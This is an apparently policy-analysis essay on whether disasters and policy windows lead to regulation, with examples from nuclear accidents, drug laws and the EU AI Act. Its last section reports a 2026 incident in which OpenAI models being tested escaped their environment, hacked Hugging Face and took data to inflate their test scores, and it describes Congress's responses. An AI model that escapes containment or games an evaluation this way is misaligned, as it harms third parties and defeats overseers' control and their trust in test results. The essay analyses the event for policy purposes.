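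The two nuclear accidents had different international results. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compares them in a study of "warning shots", events that make an extreme future risk seem real. At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, a reactor partly melted but released little radiation. Nobody died at the time, but around 140,000 people fled. A presidential commission reported, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reformed its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and by December the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants. Foreign governments sent observers and asked for the reports, but no treaty followed, because the faults lay in American regulation and the United States could fix them itself.

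A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. No treaty obliged a government to warn its neighbours, a gap that no single country could close. Within five months the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-linked body, had produced two binding conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance. It helped that the Soviet Union was already a member and that the agency employed both nuclear experts and people who could draft a treaty. The work also went quickly partly because the conventions only required governments to report accidents and arranged for mutual help, without setting safety standards for reactors.

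Three Mile Island influenced international practice only after a second accident, when the American inspection institute became the model for a world association of nuclear operators.

| Disaster | What followed | Delay | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 8 months | A bill in Congress since 1933 |
| Thalidomide, US news in July 1962 | Drug amendments | 3 months | A bill, and hearings since 1959 |
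| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Agency reform and an industry inspection body, but no treaty | 9 months to the inspection body | A national regulator |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions | 5 months | The IAEA |
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | Draft laws since 1975 |

These delays are far shorter than the decades it took to regulate flight and the telephone, but they are measured from the disaster. Measured from the first bill, the drug law took about five years and the oil law about fifteen. In these cases the disasters ended a long wait, and the laws passed quickly because most of the legislative work was already done.

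### Do worse disasters bring better policy?

All five cases are famous partly because changes followed them. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided picking cases. They used a database of 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards from 1970 to 2011 to test whether countries that had suffered more disasters, or worse ones, later improved their policies more. They found no such association across 85 countries.

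The policy data came from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations programme that governments adopted in 2005 to reduce the risk of disasters. Every two years governments reported their progress on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education, and scored themselves from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy change by subtracting a country's average score for 2007 to 2011 from its average for 2011 to 2015. A country whose average rose from 3.0 to 3.4 had a policy change of 0.4.

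The researchers measured disasters relative to each country's own past, because fifty flood deaths could be exceptional in one country and normal in another. They divided a country's average losses in 2007–2011 by its average over a longer baseline, so a score above 1 meant a worse period than usual. Australia lost 21 people and scored 2.94, while Canada lost 15 and scored 0.41. Yet Australia's policy change was 0 and Canada's was 0.05. The researchers repeated the analysis with baselines of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and with four measures of disaster: the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses.

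Accounting for income, the type of hazard or a country's starting score still revealed almost no relationship between the severity of disasters and reported improvement. Most countries reported some improvement over the period, but those with worse disasters than usual tended to report slightly less. Japan, which suffered the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, reported no change. Chile, which also had unusually heavy losses, reported the second-largest improvement. Swaziland reported the largest, after disasters that affected fewer people than usual.

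This result should lower confidence that a bad enough disaster produces reform, but it has limits. The most obvious is that the scores are self-reported. Officials may score themselves too highly, or lower their scores after a disaster has shown them what they lacked. Nohrstedt and colleagues compared the reports of Swaziland and Chile with other published research, but could not do so for all 85 countries.

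The timing is a larger problem. A country that suffered a flood in 2008 and reformed in 2009 could report a higher score by 2011. That score would count towards its starting point, making its later improvement look too small. This design would miss a response as fast as the 1938 drug act, and by Balleisen's estimate a window that ends in 2015 would also miss many slow ones. The study also left out nine countries with no recorded disasters in 2007–2011, so it compares bad periods with milder ones and can't show whether a disaster is better for policy than none at all.

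In *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022) matched 673 disasters from 2013 to 2018 with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Almost half the measures dealt with the same kind of disaster that had recently struck the region, such as flood defences after a flood. Only 17 percent dealt with a kind that had not. Where disasters were more frequent, cities reported fewer measures against other hazards, which suggests that they prepare for the kinds of disaster they have recently had at the expense of other kinds.

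Neither the number of deaths nor the number of people affected generally changed what the cities did, which agrees with Birkland's findings in the United States. Economic losses did make a difference, but only in politically stable countries and in those that appoint officials on merit. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest that costly disasters may mobilise powerful business interests, while victims' groups have fewer resources. But nearly all the cities in the most stable countries were in rich countries, which have more to lose and more capable governments, so wealth may explain much of the pattern. Recent disasters had more effect than older ones, but the effects were small overall.

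The two negative studies probably understate how often industrial accidents change the law. Unlike an earthquake, a reactor or a chatbot has an owner, whom victims can sue and politicians can summon to a hearing. Balleisen includes "villains and victims" among the things that make a serious response more likely, and Exxon was easier to blame than any hurricane. There is no comparable study of industrial accidents to test this.

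Blame can also hinder learning. Nohrstedt and colleagues note that officials under attack tend to defend themselves instead of drawing lessons. Companies have the same incentive, and they also control much of the evidence and have money to spend on lawyers. A flood isn't caused by a company that can lobby to protect itself. The negative studies also cover countries that already had agencies and policies for disasters, so they are weak evidence about whether an accident will produce the first rule for a new technology. Their finding about preparing for the last disaster does seem to apply to technological accidents too, as Deepwater Horizon suggests.

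### Why a list of laws is misleading

*The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in the journal *Natural Resources and Environment*, gives a typical list of disasters and the American laws that followed them. The discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State led to the Superfund law, the gas leak at Bhopal in India to a law on chemical emergencies, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill to the Oil Pollution Act. Each link is reasonable, but a list made by working back from laws to disasters leaves out every disaster that no law followed.

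A hypothetical country has 200 serious industrial accidents in fifty years and passes ten safety laws, each within a year after an accident. Every safety law followed a disaster, but if each law responded to one accident, 95 percent of the accidents produced no law. People quote the first fact, while someone who has just seen an accident needs the second to judge whether a law will follow.

The first figure may not even show that accidents had any influence. This country has four accidents a year on average. If they happen at random, the chance of a year without one is e⁻⁴, or about 2 percent, so a law passed on a random date would have a 98 percent chance of following an accident within a year. The chance that all ten laws would do so, as they did, is 0.98¹⁰, or a little over 80 percent.

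A fair test compares the periods after disasters with other periods. Suppose another invented country has a terrible accident in ten of its fifty years and passes a law within twelve months of three of those accidents. In the other forty years it passes two laws. A law was six times as likely after a disaster (30 percent against 5), even though seven of the ten disasters led to no law. Disasters can therefore make laws much more likely even if most lead to none, and the cases above are consistent with both claims.

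AI has already had many accidents, if accidents are defined broadly enough to include the failures collected by the Failure First project. Any future AI law will therefore almost certainly follow some AI failure, so the timing alone will not be evidence that the failure caused the law.

### What the model predicts for AI

Three conditions recur in the cases where a disaster did matter. First, the cause was clear. Investigators could trace the deaths of 1937 to one solvent and the fallout of 1986 to one reactor. Second, a proposal was ready, or nearly so. Balleisen lists earlier investment in blocked reforms among the main factors that separate significant from cosmetic change, which is close to John Kingdon's idea of a policy window. Third, an existing institution could act on the proposal, whether a committee with a bill or an agency with treaty lawyers.

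After looking at several more cases, The Option Space adds two conditions for a treaty: the harm has to cross borders, and governments' interests have to line up. One of those cases is the ozone treaty of 1987, for which institutions and substitutes were largely in place before the ozone hole was discovered. Covid-19 did more damage to more countries than Chernobyl, but its origin was disputed and the great powers were at odds. Negotiators needed more than three years to agree on a pandemic treaty. It has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States has not joined it. Fukushima had the same severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding plan.

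The Option Space uses cases that people in AI governance often mention, so its sample has some of the bias described above. It calls the result a rough map. But the conditions it names also fit the drug and oil laws, which it does not cover.

AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Many proposals already exist, and legislators can start from the text of bills such as California's SB 1047. Establishing the cause of a disaster would be harder. If an AI system crashed a financial market, the fault might lie with the model's developer, the firm that deployed it or someone who misused it, and each could blame the others. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, which has both technical experts and the standing to bring rival powers into negotiations. China and the United States each have reasons to fear falling behind.

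The prediction for national law is that a binding rule will follow within eighteen months if an AI system causes a sudden disaster, investigators agree on the cause within a few months, and the legislature already has a bill that has been through hearings. Without such a bill, the same disaster will lead to inquiries, voluntary standards and perhaps new guidance from existing agencies, but no statute in that time. The eighteen-month limit is based on the slowest of the three American laws above. A ready bill still pending eighteen months after such a disaster would count against the prediction, as would a major statute written from scratch within six months.

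New rules will probably mostly address the kind of harm that has just happened, even if experts are more worried about another kind. Any international agreement will probably be narrow, such as a duty to report accidents, and take longer than the five months it took after Chernobyl in 1986. These predictions don't imply that governments will have learned anything. The AI incidents of 2026 are an early chance to test some of them.

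### Waiting for a warning shot

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect that a limited disaster will persuade governments to act, and a few say they hope for one. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, as saying "I hope this year we get a warning shot".

Others in the same movement think this is a serious mistake, partly because it is callous to wish for deaths. They also argue that a real AI disaster would be confusing while it was happening. If an AI system running intensive care equipment caused thousands of deaths in dozens of hospitals, one hospital might blame a power cut, another might blame a faulty update, and families might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. This is a guess, but Covid-19 shows that the cause of a catastrophe can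 remain in dispute even when it affects everyone.

People may also get used to a danger that grows in steps. Armed drones and automated cyberattacks were once science fiction, and each advance is now a modest extension of the one before. Or people may conclude from a disaster that they need more AI rather than stricter rules. After a cyberattack carried out with AI, the obvious response is to buy AI that defends against cyberattacks, and a government that sees a rival use AI well in war is likely to want more of it. The critics' most serious objection is that the first disaster large enough to change minds might also be too large to recover from, or come too late for rules to help.

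The usual reply is that shocks create opportunities for regulation, whether or not anyone wants the shocks to happen, and that people who expect them will prepare differently. They will keep draft bills up to date, get to know legislators before an emergency, and avoid losing credibility by making demands that no one will accept yet. The critics mostly agree that this work is useful. But they worry that people who expect a disaster to persuade the public will neglect the slower work of explaining the risk, and that without this explanation nobody will recognise the disaster as an example of that risk.

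The historical cases suggest that it is better to prepare laws before a disaster than to wait for one. The Exxon Valdez spill would have been a bad time to start thinking about oil liability, and the drug act would probably have taken much longer if Congress had started drafting it only after the elixir deaths. Thalidomide also suggests that a disaster can prompt legislation even if it does little harm at home or happens entirely abroad. American patients were mostly spared, but Congress still acted within three months, on a bill that Kefauver had been preparing for other reasons.

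## Policy windows and the release of ChatGPT

Congress passed Senator Kefauver's drug bill because of a different problem from the one he wrote it to solve. The American political scientist John Kingdon thought such mismatches were normal. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that problems and solutions mostly develop separately, and that an issue gets onto the government's agenda when someone joins them at the right moment.

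### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon's multiple streams framework adapts a 1972 account of organisations whose members have little time, unclear goals and a poor understanding of how their own methods work. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that the framework divides policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists work on, inside and outside government. The political stream covers the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office.

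A condition such as rising rents becomes a problem only when people start to think the government should do something about it. A disaster can persuade them, but so can a new statistic or complaints about an existing programme. Meanwhile, specialists propose many ideas, most of which are dropped because they are impractical, too expensive or offensive to the people who would have to approve them. The rest may go unused for years. When a policy window opens, a policy entrepreneur, someone who puts a lot of time and effort into promoting a change, presents one of these proposals as the answer to the problem everyone is talking about. The entrepreneur has to act quickly because people's attention soon shifts.

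In this framework, Birkland's focusing events are one of several things that can open a policy window, and others, such as a popular product or a change of government, can do so without harming anyone. The framework is also stricter than a simple disaster model, because even a terrible problem doesn't lead to new rules without a workable proposal. ChatGPT is a good case for comparing the two models. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release, but its launch was not a disaster, so the disaster model would have predicted no new rules.

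### The American agenda before ChatGPT

Researchers usually reconstruct the state of the streams after a policy window opens, but for the United States we have a measurement from before. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded about 2,300 pages in 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as important to its AI strategy. The journal received the article in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so Schiff did not choose the coding categories with the chatbot in mind.

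The most common problem was how to realise AI's benefits. Together with workforce skills, security and the performance of AI systems, it accounted for 44 percent of all mentions of problems. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together accounted for about 16 percent. More than half of the proposed solutions were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, better access to data, and training.

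Schiff also counted the events that the documents cited, defining events more loosely than Birkland did, to include technical advances. Almost 96 percent of these events were economic, technical or geopolitical. Only 10 documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest, although the press had already covered harms caused by AI, including wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes.

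Using Kingdon's tests for which ideas survive, Schiff tentatively suggests that privacy did fairly well because engineers could offer technical fixes for it, while proposals to reduce inequality went further than American officials were willing to go. The study is limited because Schiff did all the coding alone and nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, so they don't show what members of Congress were drafting.

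The documents suggest that when the policy window opened, federal agencies had plans for research, standards and training, but little resembling a law on dangerous models. President Biden then issued an executive order and the government created an AI Safety Institute, but Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. Kingdon's framework would predict this outcome, though the difficulty of passing any law in Congress would also explain it.

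### How general-purpose AI entered the AI Act

The European Union was already negotiating a bill. The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants and none for spam filters. A model with thousands of possible uses did not fit this scheme. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out the gap in August 2021, as did others. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the rules that eventually filled the gap, a role close to what Kingdon meant by a policy entrepreneur.

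National governments took up the question in the Council of the EU, where a different country takes the chair every six months. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces the changes in the text up to November 2023.

| Date | Who | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission | No provisions |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council | Duties only when someone sells or uses it for a regulated purpose |
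| 2022 | France, then the Czech Republic | Duties if it might serve as a high-risk system or part of one |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Duties for all "foundation models", whatever their use |
| October 2023 | Negotiators for all three institutions | Near-agreement on tiers, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Self-regulation through a code of conduct |
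| November 2023 | Commission | Tiers again, but with weaker duties and no mention of sanctions |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Basic duties for all models and stricter ones for the most capable |

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The position included a new title on AI systems with many possible purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. ChatGPT came out far too late to have inspired it. Governments had already agreed that providers of such systems should have some duties, though few people outside the negotiations cared, so the familiar story that the chatbot surprised legislators and forced them to invent new rules is only half true. Uuk says ChatGPT made the gap "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk has an obvious interest in this version,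 but the dates support it. The release had more effect on the next stage, when Parliament wrote a separate set of duties for the models themselves.

The text then went to the trilogue, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. At a technical meeting on 9 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that there had seemed to be "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of the law passing. The three governments wanted companies to follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets, and the news agency Agence Europe reported that they also wanted some leeway on sanctions. During this dispute, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's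 chief executive, and Silicon UK reported that his dismissal had given the talks new urgency.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the member states followed in May (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Under the final text, providers must document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk". Providers of models that pose such a risk must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

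### Why the duties became weaker

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, finds that the deal dropped most of the binding duties in Parliament's text of June 2023, including checks on fundamental rights. But the deal was still much stricter than the 2021 proposal, and the three governments did not get what they had asked for in November, since some binding duties stayed in the law.

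The most familiar explanation for the retreat is American lobbying. In November 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Byte by byte* that the big technology companies had caused the retreat, with help from large member states. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had travelled to Europe to meet senior politicians, and 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with corporate interests. By March 2024 the group still thought that the American companies had won, but now argued that two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had "tipped the scales".

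These firms had unusually good access to officials for their size. Mistral had 22 employees, and within about two months of its founding it had met the head of the Commission's digital department. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been President Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It argued that the law should cover applications but not models, and the German government adopted this position.

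*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, credits smaller European firms with changing EU legislators' position. Wang notes that legislators resisted heavy lobbying by the multinationals until June 2023 and gave way only after local firms joined in. In Wang's account, the local firms had better access and shared the EU's wish for technological independence, and governments found their technical information more credible.

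The before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The June text was Parliament's opening position, which the member states had never accepted, so some softening was likely no matter who lobbied. Parliament had also given up uniform duties for all models by late October, before the three governments rebelled. Wang's explanation helps explain why France and Germany rebelled, since each had a firm to protect, but it explains Italy less well because none of these accounts names a comparable Italian firm.

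The start-ups and the American companies may also not have been rivals. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested 15 million euros. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying for looser rules. Some people involved in the negotiations over the act thought that the American companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing it for them. This suggests that the companies may have cooperated, but Mistral had its own reasons to want both a rich partner and a lighter law.

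Governments may not have needed much persuading. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) describes the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha. ChatGPT had made AI look like an industry that no country could risk missing. In April 2023, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of all the media coverage. The release of ChatGPT therefore gave Parliament a reason to regulate models and gave Berlin and Paris a reason to protect the companies that made them.

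Timing probably mattered as well. European elections were due in June 2024, and Kohn and van Neerven put the practical deadline for a deal at around February. Parliament's negotiators risked losing a law they had worked on for years, which weakened their bargaining position against governments that could accept a delay. The evidence suggests that national industrial policy started the revolt, the start-ups supplied its arguments and the deadline forced a compromise. It is harder to say how much the American companies added, since they wanted much the same thing.

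### Whether minds changed

The forum analysis that measured regulatory lags also examined attention to AI, using a worldwide news database, Google search figures and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, regulatory events rose from 0.15 to 1.00 a month. The steepest rise came during the most favourable sustained coverage of AI in the data, which is hard to reconcile with the view that frightening news drives regulation. Once the analysis accounted for public searches, the volume of news coverage added no predictive power.

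The statistical tests could not establish whether public attention led to rules or both rose along with the technology. Comparing averages before and after one date also provides weak evidence, because any steadily growing series would have a higher average afterwards. Some of the later events would have happened anyway, because the AI Act was already going through the EU's institutions.

Even if attention did speed things up, it may not have changed legislators' beliefs. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the German research institute CAIS of a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, reports that Parliament's narratives about AI stayed largely the same from 2020 to 2024. Both before and after ChatGPT's release, Parliament's documents presented AI as something governments can control, called for coordinated regulation and portrayed the people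 and organisations involved mostly positively.

Parliament's narratives about AI therefore barely changed in the years when it wrote its first duties for foundation models. ChatGPT may have moved an existing belief up the agenda without altering it. It may also be that a study of broad narratives can't detect learning about policy tools, such as the discovery that a law that regulates AI by its uses is hard to apply to a model with thousands of uses. But the institute and others had explained that difficulty in August 2021, and the Council was working on it by November. If policy learning occurred, much of it took place among specialists more than a year before the window opened. Official documents are also compromises, so they could hide changes of mind among individual members.

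*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary findings suggest that academics led the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet, and that the debate has become more concerned with risk. However, greater concern among academics who write for newspapers does not show that legislators have become more concerned.

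Cédric O publicly changed his position on regulation. As a minister in 2022, he said "we need more regulation". A year later, while working for Mistral, he helped launch an open letter from 150 companies warning that the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. His change of employer is a simpler explanation for the shift than anything he may have learned about the technology in between.

### Recognising a window in time

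By December 2024, people who had campaigned for AI safety laws were reassessing the policy window that ChatGPT had opened. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argued that it had been too small for their ambitions. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, Biden's executive order looked fragile, and the AI Act was unpopular in the countries that mattered most to European AI.

Leicht argues that trying to regulate harms that have not yet happened has immediate drawbacks and distant benefits, and creates an organised opposition. Leicht would have used the window to build up the AI safety institutes, so that their advice would be influential when a later window opened. This plan is plausible, but Leicht admits that it works only if AI's dangers grow gradually enough to give some warning. The European rules on models have also outlasted the executive order, which President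 Trump soon revoked.

Leicht could judge the size of the window only after it had closed, which illustrates the main objection to Kingdon's framework. If a law passes, a researcher can find an earlier event that drew attention and call it a window, and if no law passes, the researcher can say that the streams never came together, so the framework fits either result. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge that critics have long complained that its concepts are loosely defined and poorly measured, and that scholars often use Kingdon's terms to mean different things. The framework's popularity doesn't answer these criticisms, since DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited its main texts, but only 334 whose abstracts said that they applied or tested it.

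Defenders of Kingdon's framework have replied to critics by setting out shared hypotheses and testing them in different countries. They can also fairly point out that Kingdon set out to explain how issues reach the agenda, so a window that produces debate but no law does not refute his theory. But that narrower aim makes the original theory less useful for predicting when binding rules will come. Later scholars have extended the framework to explain decisions as well, and their claims about decisions can be tested and shown to be false.

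Researchers can measure the streams in advance. Schiff showed how to do this for problems and proposals, and legislative records show which bills have had hearings. Some windows also open on known dates. Kingdon noted that budgets and laws due for renewal bring regular opportunities, and scheduled elections can also be identified without hindsight.

### What the framework predicts for AI

If a new AI system attracts as much public attention as ChatGPT did without causing a disaster, a legislature already negotiating a text on the subject will probably reach a political agreement within eighteen months. The EU took a year, despite the revolt. Where no such text is under negotiation, the government will probably produce executive orders, new institutes and voluntary commitments in that time, but no major statute. An EU-style negotiation still deadlocked after eighteen months would count against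 this prediction, as would a major law written from scratch in that time.

China's quick rules on generative AI are less of an exception than they seem, because its regulators had just finished their rules on AI-generated media and so had much of a proposal ready. The eighteen-month limit is uncertain because it rests mainly on the European case.

Some policy windows open on a schedule. The US Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year since the early 1960s, and it must also pass spending bills. A senator who can't get a vote on a small AI measure can try to attach it to one of these. Most new binding federal provisions on AI should therefore become law inside larger bills, and they should be narrow, because a controversial addition puts the whole bill at risk. This prediction is wrong if most such provisions over the next five years pass as separate statutes. Because Congress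 takes up these bills every year, an AI clause in one of them is not evidence that a recent scandal or product launch had any influence.

Elections can close policy windows as well as open them. Bills that the current US Congress has not passed by the time it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next European Parliament elections are due in June 2029. If negotiators are still working on a major AI law in late 2028, they will probably either settle by about February 2029, perhaps on weaker terms than Parliament wants, or leave the law to the next Parliament, which would delay it by most of a year.

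## The AI incidents of 2026 and what governments did next

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited, but many people called it a warning shot. The disaster model and Kingdon's framework both predict how governments will respond to such an event, and the months since July are a first chance to test those predictions.

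OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the models reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and took information that helped them score higher on the test. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The day counts below start from 16 July, five days before OpenAI's disclosure.

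| Date in 2026 | Day | Event | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 0 | Hugging Face announces the attack | Company statement |
| 21 July | 5 | OpenAI says its models did it | Company statement |
| 23 July | 7 | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Bill |
| 26 August | 41 | OpenAI publishes its findings | Company statement |
| 9 September | 55 | California's governor announces two signed laws on AI audits | Binding state law |
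| 10 September | 56 | News breaks of bipartisan Senate talks | Draft bill |
| 14–16 September | 60–62 | Congress debates industry leaders' warnings and prepares to leave | Statements |
| 29 September | 75 | President Trump and six companies publish an accord | Voluntary commitment |
| 3 November | 110 | Midterm elections | Election |
| 19 November | 126 | A House sponsor outlines a revised AI bill | Summary without bill text |
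| 3 December | 140 | The White House announces deadlines under the accord | Voluntary commitment |

The only binding rules in the table are California's, and the state has until 2028 and 2029 to set up the assessors and the register of auditors the rules require.

### The kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking this ability and up to $20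 million a day for defying an order.

Two days is very little time to write a bill with cost thresholds and a scale of fines, so Lieu and Moran had probably started before the breach. Like Senator Kefauver's drug bill, theirs may not fit the event that drew attention to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The July breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could still argue that the bill would apply, because the break-in itself took place outside the test and OpenAI had already released one of the other models involved. But if Lieu and Moran had designed the bill around the breach, they would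 be unlikely to have left its coverage open to argument.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks after an election before new members take office.

### September

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out on 26 August, alongside an investigation by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Congress became much more active two weeks later, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction.

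*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. The negotiators were Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse), people with knowledge of the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. OpenAI was also lobbying for a law, and had emailed congressional offices the day before Gold's report to ask them to "act now".

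The draft included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and it would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 14 September, when that article appeared, the negotiators already disagreed about how far to go. Meanwhile, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

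Congress had almost no time to act before the November election. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported on 16 September that most members were leaving that week and would not return until after the vote. House leaders also disagreed about whether Congress should act at all. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately".

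A few senators tried a shortcut called unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless someone objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to use it for a kill switch that companies, rather than the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had stopped a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further and proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (PBS News, 2026) covered on 23 September.

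On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that no committee would take up their bill before the election. Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that the senators could even introduce it by then, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

### The White House Accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord isn't limited to future systems that surpass humans. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. These promises were voluntary, and the accord gave no dates.

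The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, announce a timetable for technical safety controls and hire an outside auditor, though there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for the safety controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

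These promises are public. In August the White House briefed a handful of technology companies on a separate voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but it had not published the details by 10 September. LaCasse reported that day that more than two dozen advocates were asking for the details and that a non-profit, Protect Democracy, had gone to court to get them.

### What OpenAI had to report

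OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, about the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, argues that the AI Act deserves less credit for this than it may seem to.

The act requires the makers of models that pose a systemic risk to report any "serious incident" without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

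- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which the models didn't damage. On a literal reading, OpenAI had nothing to report. The definition fits badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular use and didn't adapt it when they added the chapter on models.

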